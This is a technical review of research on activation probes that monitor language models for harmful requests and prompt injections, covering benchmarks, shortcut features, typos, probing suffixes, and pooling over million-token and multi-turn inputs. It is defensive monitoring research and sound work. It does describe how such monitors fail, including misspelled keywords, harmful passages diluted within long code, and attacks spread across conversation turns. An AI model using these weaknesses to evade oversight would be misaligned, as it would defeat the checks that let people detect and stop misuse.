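If a model's activations represent harm separately from wording, a probe trained on matched pairs should beat any classifier that uses only the text. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before their training as chat assistants. The experiment used all 450 XSTest prompts, including 200 unsafe questions written to match safe ones, such as "How can I kill a person?" to match "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by the kind of confusion, such as double meanings or historical events, and always tested on a group left out of training.

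The probes' AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.73, and prompt length alone did no better than guessing. The probes outperformed the text-only classifiers in every group for every model. Since the alarming words appear in both classes, the activations must contain information about these questions that a simple count of words or characters does not capture.

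Much of that advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, a benchmark by different researchers. It contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are not, and 655 that moderation models judged toxic. The XSTest-trained probes separated these two groups with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless ones, and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. All of the probes separated toxic prompts from Alpaca instructions with an AUC above 0.94. The probes are therefore much better at detecting a sensitive subject than at distinguishing harmful requests about it from harmless ones. Some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels in OR-Bench, since the labels come from automated moderation.

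The scores also shifted between the two benchmarks. The threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Matched pairs helped the probes on new kinds of question within XSTest, but the boundary they learned from its 450 prompts, all in one style, did not transfer to OR-Bench.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Besides phrasing, a probe may confuse harmfulness with the model's own intention to refuse. Chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so in a typical training set the two go together. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a difference between them in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. (This is a different group from the one that collected WildChat.)

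A chat model's software adds fixed formatting tokens after the user's message. Zhao and colleagues compared the activation at the last token of the message with the one at the last formatting token. At each position they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted, giving two centres, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$. They then scored other activations $h$ by

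$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, so a positive score means $h$ is more similar to the refused harmful requests.

The informative cases are the model's mistakes, where it accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At the end of the user's message, activations for accepted harmful requests mostly fell on the harmful side, and those for refused harmless requests mostly fell on the harmless side. At the last formatting token, the activations instead grouped by whether the model refused.

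Grouping alone doesn't show that a model uses this information, so the researchers also changed the activations while the model ran. After a harmless request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The models normally answered "No". When the researchers pushed the request's activations in the harmfulness direction (the difference between the harmful and harmless centres at the end of the message), the models began to answer "Certainly". Pushing in the corresponding refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". In Llama 2 the two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of only about 0.1.

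This is the strongest evidence here that a language model represents harmfulness in a way that affects its judgments. It does not show that the direction represents only harm. Most of the harmful examples came from AdvBench and a similar benchmark, and the harmless ones largely from Alpaca, so the difference between their averages probably reflects style as well as harm. The comparison of the two directions is also imperfect, because the refusal direction had little effect unless the researchers applied it to more tokens, including the formatting tokens. They call the paper an existence proof and acknowledge that other models may mix harmfulness and refusal.

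A harm probe trained on the last formatting token may learn to predict refusals. It would then tend to miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch. This might explain why moving the probe to that token in *When Benchmarks Lie* raised recall on HarmBench but lowered it on injections hidden in emails. Models are trained to refuse openly harmful requests, but they often fail to distinguish an injection from an ordinary instruction. No one has tested this explanation on those probes.

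### A detector built on the harmfulness direction

Zhao and colleagues turned their score into a detector, Latent Guard, by averaging $s$ over all layers at the end of the user's message and flagging any prompt with a positive result. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set the centres. It correctly classified 79% to 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts that the models had wrongly refused. However, the pool of harmless examples included other XSTest prompts, so the test prompts were not an entirely new kind of input.

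Real user prompts, from ToxicChat, were harder to classify. The versions built on Llama 3 and Qwen2 caught 32% and 34% of the unsafe prompts, while flagging 17% and 20% of the safe ones. The Llama 2 version caught 73% but also flagged 65% of the safe prompts. Reading activations where harmfulness is clearest therefore did not prevent poor performance on unfamiliar data.

The Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions of the detector caught between 20% and 53% of a set of harmful texts from OpenAI, depending on the category. After the researchers added a small number of harmful examples from the same set (50 in the case they describe), the detectors caught between 83% and 96%. Zhao and colleagues treat this as an easy fix, but they report no false positive rate for the adjusted detector on that set. Adding harmful examples from a new source moves the harmful centre towards all text from that source, harmful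 or not, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise OpenAI's dataset.

### Identifying the source dataset

Fomin measured how much activations reveal about a prompt's origin by training a classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from. The classifier was right for 89.1% of prompts using Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer activations, and for 96.6% using sparse autoencoder features. Always naming the largest of the 18 datasets would be right about 14% of the time.

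When a dataset contains only one class, knowing that an example came from it is enough to know the label. But datasets also differ in subject, which activations represent, so a classifier can tell business emails from password-stealing attempts without using any quirk of how researchers built the datasets. High accuracy at identifying the source dataset shows that a shortcut was available to the harm probe, but not whether the probe used it.

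To test whether the harm probe uses information about which dataset an example came from, Fomin found the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset. These directions accounted for about 9.2% of the squared length of the probe's weight vector, compared with an expected 0.4% for 16 random directions in the 4,096-dimensional space. The probe therefore uses information about the source far more than chance would predict, though over 90% of its weight lies in other directions.

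He then removed these directions from every activation. If the columns of $V$ are the 16 directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the new activation is

$$x' = x - VV^{\top}x$$

Removing these directions lowered average accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random sets of 16 directions changed it by 0.02 points on average. The effect varied widely between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21 points on LLMail and falling by 34 on InjecAgent. Removing only shortcuts should have raised average accuracy, so some of the directions that identify a dataset evidently also help to detect attacks. Deleting them all therefore removes useful information along with the shortcuts.

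### Weights that depend on one dataset

Fomin also looked for individual shortcuts among the autoencoder features. If a feature reflects something general about attacks, its weight in the harm probe should stay about the same whichever dataset he leaves out. His measure, coefficient retention, is the lowest ratio of new weight to full weight:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$. Two invented features show how this works.

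| Training data | Weight of feature A | Weight of feature B |
|---|---|---|
| All three datasets | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Without dataset 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Without dataset 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Without dataset 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Retention | 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.10 | 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.80 |

Feature A gets almost all its weight from dataset 3, while feature B keeps at least 80% of its weight in every round. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B.

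These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and one of 0.7 gives 56%. Counting more features also raises the share, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200 at a cut-off of 0.5.

Fomin sorted Llama's 14 shortcuts by whether they were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. Eight were not, which suggests that they mainly identify a dataset. The other six were, so a developer who checked only how often each feature occurs in the two classes would have taken them for real signs of an attack. One of these six lost 97% of its weight when a single dataset was missing. The sorting also depends on the cut-off, because only one of the 14 was active at least twice as often on malicious prompts.

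A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a secret password, accounts for six of Llama's 14 shortcuts. Every Mosscap prompt comes with the same system message, which contains the password, and a feature that detects this text is a true shortcut. But Mosscap is also almost the only source of such attacks in the collection. A feature that detects requests to reveal a secret would also lose weight without Mosscap, even though it represents a real sign of an attack, so retention cannot distinguish it from a shortcut.

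Deleting the shortcuts had almost no effect on accuracy. Without its 14 shortcuts, Llama's mean AUC on the left-out datasets that contain both classes fell by 0.1 points, from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another. Setting Gemma's 22 shortcuts to zero raised average accuracy by 0.7 points. Fomin concludes that other features carry the same information, and explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between familiar and left-out datasets. The result does not rule out shortcuts in general as a cause, because the same dataset-specific information could be spread over many of the autoencoder's other features.

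## Effects of language, chat template and surrounding text

Some datasets consist of one-line requests, while others place the request inside an email or after a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). These differences in surrounding text can change a probe's score even when the correct label stays the same, and so can a change of language or a spelling mistake.

### One request in four forms

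A chat template is fixed text that software puts around a conversation before the model processes it. It includes special tokens that mark who wrote each part and where it ends. The table shows an invented request in four forms.

| Form | What the model receives, in order |
|---|---|
| Bare string | "How do I open a locked phone?" |
| Chat template | a marker that opens the user's turn; the request; a marker that ends the turn; markers that open the model's reply |
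| System prompt | instructions for a repair shop's help desk; then everything in the row above |
| Pasted document | a marker that opens the user's turn; four pages of a police report; the request; the same closing markers |

The last token of the bare string is a question mark, so the activation there depends partly on the user's punctuation. In the other three forms, the probe can read the activation at the marker that ends the user's turn. This marker is the same in every conversation, so activations there differ only because of the earlier text, which includes the system prompt and the police report as well as the request.

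Some of this influence is useful. The repair shop's instructions make an innocent purpose more likely, and a report that the phone is stolen makes it less likely. A change in the score is an error only if the added text is irrelevant to whether the request is harmful.

### Where the probe reads

In Llama 3.1's template, four tokens follow the marker that ends the user's turn: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a blank line. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin trained probes at the end-of-turn marker and at the blank line, just before the model's reply. The table gives accuracy (in %) on datasets left out of training, at layer 31 (the last) and layer 27.

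| Left-out dataset | Layer 31, end of turn | Layer 31, blank line | Layer 27, end of turn | Layer 27, blank line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 42.8 | 65.0 | 44.8 | 65.0 |
| AdvBench | 90.8 | 97.7 | 89.0 | 95.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 78.6 | 85.7 | 80.0 | 86.1 |
| LLMail | 71.4 | 29.1 | 84.0 | 24.1 |
| InjecAgent | 98.9 | 94.9 | 99.9 | 72.1 |
| BIPIA | 63.1 | 63.3 | 59.9 | 49.8 |
| All 17, weighted by size | 81.8 | 78.9 | 82.3 | 76.5 |

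The gain on HarmBench and the loss on LLMail appear at both layers, so the choice of layer probably doesn't explain them. Moving the probe to the blank line raised accuracy on the three sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks by 6 to 22 points. Accuracy on the three sets of injections fell in five of six comparisons, as expected if probes at the blank line partly predict refusals.

The end-of-turn marker has the higher size-weighted average partly because the injection datasets are large. If every dataset counts equally, both positions average about 81% at the last layer. The better position therefore depends on whether a developer worries more about open requests or hidden instructions.

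The choice of layer also affects some datasets much more than others. At the end-of-turn marker, recall on HarmBench was between 43% and 46% at all five layers that Fomin tried. Accuracy on BIPIA fell from 63% at layer 31 to 14% at layer 25 and 7% at layer 19.

### Ordinary typos

A spelling mistake changes the input without changing what the user wants. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how such mistakes affect activations and probes. All three work for Zenity, which uses activation probes in its own monitoring.

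They replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, as in "Crance" for "France". At the misspelled token, the activation kept its length but rotated by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer. If an activation of length $R$ rotates by an angle $\theta$, it moves a distance of

$$\|x' - x\| = 2R\sin(\theta/2)$$

A linear probe's sum $w \cdot x + b$ can change by at most the distance the activation moves times the length of $w$. A rotation of 50° moves the activation by $0.85R$, where $R$ is the activation's length. The typo's effect fades quickly because later tokens draw on the whole text, and the typo is only a small part of it. Ten tokens after the typo, the rotation in Llama's last layer was about 5°, a distance of $0.08R$.

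A typo matters most when it is close to the token the probe reads. Replacing a final question mark with a slash, one token before the reading position, rotated Llama's activation by 26°, compared with an average angle of 35° between two unrelated prompts at that position.

In Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, David and colleagues trained a linear probe on 29 datasets and then made up to five small edits to each test prompt, mostly near the end, such as changing "password" to "passwird" or removing a full stop. The edits changed an average of 3.3 characters per prompt and lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. The researchers had already reset the threshold for the edited text, so a developer could not recover the loss by doing the same. AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925.

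The paper describes these edits as a stress test rather than a sample of how people type. It cites an estimate that over 40% of real inputs contain typos or grammatical errors, but that doesn't mean several errors usually occur next to the reading position. Deliberate misspelling may do more damage. In an earlier study cited in the paper, misspelling the harmful keywords in AdvBench prompts lowered probe accuracy from about 95% to 80%.

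Typos also lowered recall much less than a change of dataset did. On seven left-out datasets that contain both classes, the linear probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate averaged 39% on clean text and 35% on text with typos. The average drop was small partly because the probe caught little even on clean text. On SafeGuard, where clean recall was 93.5%, typos lowered it to 85.4%.

Pooling reduces the effect of typos near the end, because the probe no longer depends on a single activation. The next table shows the percentage-point change in recall at a 1% false positive rate on familiar datasets. In the last column, every second word is misspelled.

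| Probe | Edits mostly near the end | Every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, end-of-turn marker only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, average of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention probe, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Probe that picks the highest-scoring tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging over all tokens works well when few of them are misspelled, but does worst when misspellings are spread throughout the prompt. The attention probe can give less weight to misspelled tokens, so it is less sensitive to where they occur. Training the linear probe on misspelled prompts recovered about 70% of its lost performance.

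### Reading after added text

Since a typo's effect fades with distance, David and colleagues also tried reading the probe further from the user's words. Their software adds a suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's turn, asking the model to reflect on the message and answer it completely, and the probe reads at the end of the suffix. The software then discards the suffix and returns to the stored state from just before it, so the suffix doesn't change the model's reply.

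The extra computation took under 4 milliseconds for a single request in their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model. In batches of 32 requests, it added about 35% to the processing time for short prompts and 3% for long ones.

With a probe trained at the new position, the edits lowered recall on familiar datasets by 0.6 points instead of 12. The template contributed to this improvement, since the remaining rotation was about twice as large when the same suffix was placed inside the user's turn instead of in a separate system turn.

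The suffix's protection against typos did not carry over to left-out datasets. On these datasets, the suffix raised recall on text without typos from 39% to 47% at a 1% false positive rate, but typos lowered recall by 4.5 points with the suffix, compared with 3.5 points without it.

### Asking the model to classify the request

The suffix can also ask the model about the property that the probe is meant to detect. Tillman and Mossing (2025) called this prompted probing in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. Using a version of GPT-4o, they followed each passage with a yes-or-no question, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the activation at the last token. This probe needed fewer labelled examples than an ordinary last-token probe to reach a similar AUC.

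Tillman and Mossing put the conversation into a new message as quoted text, so the model had to process it a second time. This also changed the format and the reading position and added a question, so it is hard to tell what caused the improvement.

David and Fomin, also at Zenity, tried to separate these causes. They added suffixes to the original conversation and discarded them after the reading, as in the typo study. The suffixes all began with the same words and had similar lengths, but asked for different things. The table gives the change in AUC compared with no suffix, in points out of 100, averaged over nine left-out datasets.

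| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Make a two-way decision, with no set answer format | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
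| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify produces the gain, regardless of the criterion. But in their own results, asking Llama to classify by length lowered the AUC, so the criterion has some effect. On Gemma, even the fact about the ocean helped, which suggests that part of the gain there comes from moving the reading position.

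The two sets of labels also give very different results when a developer can accept only a few false positives. The next table shows this for Llama.

| Suffix | HarmBench AUC | HarmBench recall at 1% false positives | Mean recall at 1%, nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.809 | 24.2% | 30.9% |
| A or B | 0.900 | 4.5% | 22.5% |
| Malicious or benign | 0.911 | 44.8% | 50.5% |

The A/B suffix improved the ranking of most HarmBench prompts but lowered recall at this threshold. This can happen when a few harmless prompts score very high, because the threshold then has to rise above nearly all of them while the AUC barely changes. A developer who compared these suffixes by AUC would see little difference, even though the probe catches ten times as many HarmBench prompts with one suffix as with the other.

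Naming the real classes raised mean recall at this threshold by 20 points on Llama, 24 on Gemma and 4.5 on Qwen. David and Fomin attribute Qwen's small gain in AUC partly to its high starting point, about 0.94 on average. But Qwen's mean recall without a suffix was only about 30%, similar to Llama's, so its recall had plenty of room to improve. They ran Qwen in its reasoning mode and the other models without one, and did not test whether this explains the difference.

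Suffixes also helped probes that pool all tokens, raising AUC in 92% of the combinations of model, layer, probe and suffix. The best suffix wording varied between probes, so a developer would have to choose it by testing. All the test data were single-turn chat prompts.

### System prompts, tool calls and pasted text

There is much less evidence on text that comes before a request. Neither *When Benchmarks Lie* nor *Latent Undertow* scored the same requests with and without a system prompt or a pasted document. Their datasets contain both kinds of text, but the surrounding text varies with the type of attack and the author of the prompts.

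The clearest sign that format affects scores comes from harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools. David and colleagues left each of four datasets out of training in turn and tested the linear probe on the one left out. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 93% of xLAM and 99.6% of APIGen-MT, which both contain such conversations, but less than 1% of the ordinary instructions in Alpaca and Dolly.

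The training data contained about 6,000 examples of attacks on tool-using models, more than the harmless tool-use examples that remained in either round. The probe may have learned to treat the format of tool calls as a sign of attack, though the researchers did not test this. With attention pooling, the probe flagged only 0.5% of xLAM but still flagged 97% of APIGen-MT, whose conversations have several turns.

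These failures would make the linear probe unusable on a product whose traffic is mostly tool calls. They don't show how a system prompt or a long pasted document would affect the score of an otherwise ordinary request. Measuring that would require scoring several versions of each request, with added text that doesn't change its correct label.

### Probes trained in English

Most curated training sets are in English, but a probe trained on them could still work in other languages if the model represents the same idea similarly in each. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) gives evidence of such similarity for grammar, but not for harm.

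Tillman and Mossing trained probes on the English passages in OpenAI's moderation data, which experts had labelled for harassment and violence, and tested them on the non-English passages. Among probes with similar AUCs on English, prompted probes did relatively well on other languages. Probes that pooled sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary last-token probes.

This ranks the methods but does not show how much accuracy falls when the language changes, because the English and non-English test sets contain different passages and one set may be harder. In some of the study's transfer tests, AUC was higher on the unfamiliar kind of data than on the familiar kind. The non-English part is also small, since the whole test set has only 522 passages. Translating the same requests into several languages would give a cleaner comparison, if the translations preserved their meaning.

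*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports a more favourable result for autoencoder features, which transferred to toxicity detection in languages absent from the classifier's training data. Toxicity is narrower than harm, since a polite request for malware is harmful but contains no abusive language. The two studies also pool and select features differently, so they do not settle whether autoencoder features help a harm probe work across languages.

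*When Benchmarks Lie* includes a dataset of multilingual jailbreaks. When Fomin left it out of training, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 56% of its prompts, compared with 79% accuracy on WildJailbreak. Language may explain part of the gap, but the two datasets also contain different jailbreaks, and the same probe caught an even smaller share of HarmBench, which is in English.

### Personal data in Rakuten's traffic

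Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with the Japanese technology company Rakuten to test probes that detect personal data in real English and Japanese messages from users of Rakuten's AI agents. The probes were trained on synthetic text. On real data, probes built on sparse autoencoder features did much better than other kinds and performed about as well as prompted language models at far lower cost. A Goodfire customer story adds that these probes also performed best on non-English and noisy data. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result, because its business is interpretability and it supplied the system.

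The study is relevant to harm probes because it also took probes from synthetic examples to real multilingual traffic, and the choice of probe made a large difference. It is weaker evidence about how accurate a harm probe would be, because a phone number or address is often recognisable from a few words, while judging harm may require working out the purpose of the whole request. People seeking help with an attack also have a reason to disguise what they want, unlike most users who mention their own address.

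The advantage of autoencoder features may not generalize either, since these features did worse than ordinary linear probes in Smith and colleagues' test of harmful intent.

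## Long inputs and multi-turn conversations

Pasting a document into a request changes the input's format and makes it longer. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues measured the effect of length using their cyber-attack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of these probes on short prompts and a few conversations, then tested them on prompts containing up to a million tokens of code.

The researchers built each long prompt from a short one, either an ordinary coding request from real traffic or an attack request. They had Gemini recall public code repositories related to the request, then added code from them until the prompt was close to Gemini's length limit. In the attacks, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They dropped 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the requests also appeared in the training data.

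The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks all have fewer than 10,000. The team also chose every threshold using only short prompts, so very long inputs affected neither the probes' weights nor their thresholds.

### Five ways to pool token scores

The method of pooling largely determines how a probe handles long inputs. Let $s_j$ be a linear probe's sum for token $j$, before the sigmoid, in an input of $n$ tokens. Mean pooling takes the average:

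$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, pointed out that the harmful part of a long input may be too small to affect this average. Their alternative, developed at Anthropic, is an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens the most weight. The final score is the highest value that the moving average reaches:

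$$E_0 = 0, \qquad E_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)E_{j-1}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_j E_j$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the newest token has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The probe still trains on means and uses the moving average only at inference.

In the attention probe that Kramár and colleagues used, a small neural network first turns each activation into a shorter vector $y_j$. Each of several "heads" then has two learned vectors, $q_h$ for how much weight a token gets and $v_h$ for the token's score:

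$$\text{score} = \sum_{h} \frac{\sum_{j} e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j} e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}$$

The software can compute this formula by keeping running totals of the sums in its numerator and denominator, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however many came before it.

Kramár and colleagues proposed two further methods. MultiMax drops the averaging, and each head contributes its highest token score from anywhere in the input:

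$$\text{score} = \sum_{h} \max_j \,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

The other method, the maximum of rolling means, takes an attention-weighted average within every run of $m$ neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest. For one head, this is

$$\text{score} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

The researchers set $m$ to 10 and used ten heads. They selected this probe for most of their later experiments.

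### A harmful passage in 100,000 tokens

Suppose that harmless tokens score −2, harmful tokens score +6, and the probe flags any input whose pooled score is above 0. An input of 100,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 50 tokens. Its mean score is

$$\frac{50 \times 6 + 99{,}950 \times (-2)}{100{,}000} = -1.996$$

An input with no harmful tokens has a mean of −2. Lowering the threshold would not help in practice, because average scores differ between harmless documents by far more than 0.004.

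Taking a maximum solves this problem but makes the probe sensitive to errors on single tokens. The next table compares the harmful input with a harmless one in which a single token scores +6 by mistake.

| Pooling | 50 harmful tokens in a row | One stray +6 in a harmless input |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.996 | −2.000 |
| Moving average with α = 0.5, maximum | +6.0 | +2.0 |
| Plain maximum over tokens | +6.0 | +6.0 |
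| Ten-token mean, maximum | +6.0 | −1.2 |

Only the ten-token mean classifies both inputs correctly. That mean rises above 0 only if at least three of the ten tokens are stray. The moving average fails because α is large. With α = 1/8, the stray token would raise the average only to −1.

Stray scores matter more as inputs get longer. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false spike, and spikes are independent, a plain maximum flags a harmless input of $n$ tokens with probability

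$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^n$$

The chance of at least one spike is then 1% for 1,000 tokens, 63% for 100,000 and 99.99% for 900,000. On the same assumptions, three spikes almost never fall within the same ten tokens. But real spikes are not independent, because a harmless passage about an exploit could raise the scores of many neighbouring tokens at once. A rolling mean does not protect against that kind of error.

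Attention pooling can avoid dilution only if it gives harmful tokens enough extra weight. In this example, the harmful tokens need a quarter of the total weight to bring the score up to 0. Each harmful token therefore needs about 6 times the weight of a harmless one in a 1,000-token input, 666 times in a 100,000-token input, and 6,700 times in a million-token input. Training on short inputs does little to push a probe toward such extreme weights.

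### Results on million-token prompts

The results of Kramár and colleagues match this arithmetic closely. The table gives the percentage of attacks missed and of harmless prompts flagged.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless flagged | Long harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 13.6 |
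| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 82.1 |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The probes perform similarly on short prompts, so a developer who saw only the first column would not know that attention pooling misses 88% of long attacks. The paper gives "overtriggering" on long inputs as the reason for replacing attention pooling, but in its results the problem was missed attacks, and attention pooling flagged none of the long harmless prompts.

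The harmless columns give the cleaner comparison. The long harmless prompts use coding requests from the short harmless test set, so the two columns differ mainly in the added code. That code raised the false positive rate of the 20-head MultiMax probe from 1% to 82%. Each head can take its maximum from a different token, so a probe with more heads has more chances to pick up a misleadingly high score. MultiMax results also varied widely with the random starting weights, so the exact figure may not be repeatable.

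The moving average's 13.6% may not apply to Anthropic's original version, because Cunningham and colleagues passed each token's sum through the sigmoid before averaging, while Kramár and colleagues averaged the raw sums. With raw sums, a single token at +20 would raise an average of −2 to +9. Applying the sigmoid first caps each token's value at 1, so the same token would raise the average from 0.12 to 0.56. Against that background, no single token could push the average past a threshold of 0.6, however high its sum.

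Counting both misses and false alarms, the rolling attention probe did best among the probes trained without long prompts. The percentages imply a test set of about 231 long attacks and 812 long harmless prompts, so its 3.0% miss rate represents seven missed attacks. The true miss rate could plausibly be between 1.5% and 6%. The researchers chose this probe after seeing the test results, which biases the comparison slightly in its favour.

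A false positive rate of 1.2% on ordinary coding requests would still be high for a large service. The team first chose thresholds with a weight of 1 on missed attacks, then raised the weight to 5 because the probes missed too many. With the original weight, the same probe flagged 0.4% of long harmless prompts and missed 10% of long attacks.

Some of the long attacks are easier to detect than their length suggests. Each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so a request at the start gets the same token scores as it would without the code. A probe that takes the maximum score will therefore flag it whenever it would flag the request alone. A request at the end is a harder test because almost a million tokens of code come before it and may change its activations. The published averages combine all three positions.

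The test also leaves a wide range of lengths untested. Prompts in WildChat average about 300 tokens, and even a long report or a few source files would come to tens of thousands, well short of a million. At those lengths, the moving average's false positive rate is probably lower and attention pooling may miss fewer attacks, but these results do not show where either begins to fail. The added text is all code, which may be an unusually difficult background for a cyber-attack probe because attackers and programmers share much of their vocabulary.

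### Changing the pooling or the training data

The last row of the table shows that attention pooling can handle long inputs once it has trained on them, but the cost rose by a factor of 22. In a model whose activations have 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, a million-token prompt produces about 8 gigabytes of activations at one layer. The full training set no longer fits in the processors' memory, so the software has to keep moving data in and out.

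The rolling attention probe came close to the same accuracy on long prompts without this extra compute. A probe that takes less compute to train is also easier to retrain when attacks or policies change. However, a new pooling method only stops harmless tokens from diluting the overall score, and it cannot correct individual token scores that the added text has changed. Training on long examples can help with both problems.

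The team also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The search started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Partway through, it found a design close to MultiMax. The final design uses both the highest and the lowest value of each feature across the input. It missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts.

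That result is weaker evidence about transfer from short to long inputs. The final probe's weights were trained on short prompts and conversations, but AlphaEvolve had used some long prompts to score the designs during its search. The search does support using maxima, since AlphaEvolve found them without the researchers suggesting them.

### Conversations with several turns

Real conversations often have several turns, while most curated sets contain only single requests. A multi-turn conversation repeats the chat template's markers, mixes the user's words with the model's, and may contain only one harmful turn among several harmless ones. These features can dilute a probe's score even in a conversation of only a few hundred tokens.

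Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on synthetic conversations about cybersecurity. Some become openly malicious in later turns, and the others resemble them but stay harmless. The training data included conversations, but only 41 of the roughly 3,200 listed examples were attacks of this kind. The next table gives the percentage of attacks missed and harmless conversations flagged by the probes and by two Gemini models that the team prompted as judges.

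| Classifier | Attack conversations missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Linear, moving average | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| MultiMax | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 13.5 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 20.9 | 13.1 |

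On multi-turn conversations, the mean and the moving average make the same kinds of errors as on long prompts. The moving average flagged 17% of single harmless messages about security, but 75% of the harmless conversations. With more tokens on a sensitive subject, the moving average has more chances to reach a high score.

Better pooling helped much less on multi-turn conversations than on long prompts. The selected probe missed 26% of attack conversations, about three times its miss rate on short attacks. Attention pooling, which had failed on long prompts, was only about ten points worse than the selected probe.

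The two columns also suggest that many of these classifiers differ mainly in how they trade off misses against false alarms. The two error rates add up to between 31 and 40 points for ten of the thirteen probes in the study, and to 33 and 34 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Pooling is probably not the main obstacle, because the two Gemini models read the conversation as text, without pooling token scores, and still don't do clearly better than most of the probes. It seems more likely that these conversations are hard to tell apart, or that some of the labels are debatable.

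Moving the threshold involves the same trade-off. With the lower weight on missed attacks, the selected probe flagged 1.6% of the harmless conversations but missed 39% of the attacks.

These false positive rates do not apply to everyday chat, because all the harmless conversations are hard negatives and the study has no test set of ordinary conversations about topics like recipes or homework. The sample is also small, since the percentages imply only 61 harmless conversations. The selected probe's 11.5% is therefore seven false alarms, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%. The miss rate estimate is more precise because it comes from about 259 attack conversations.

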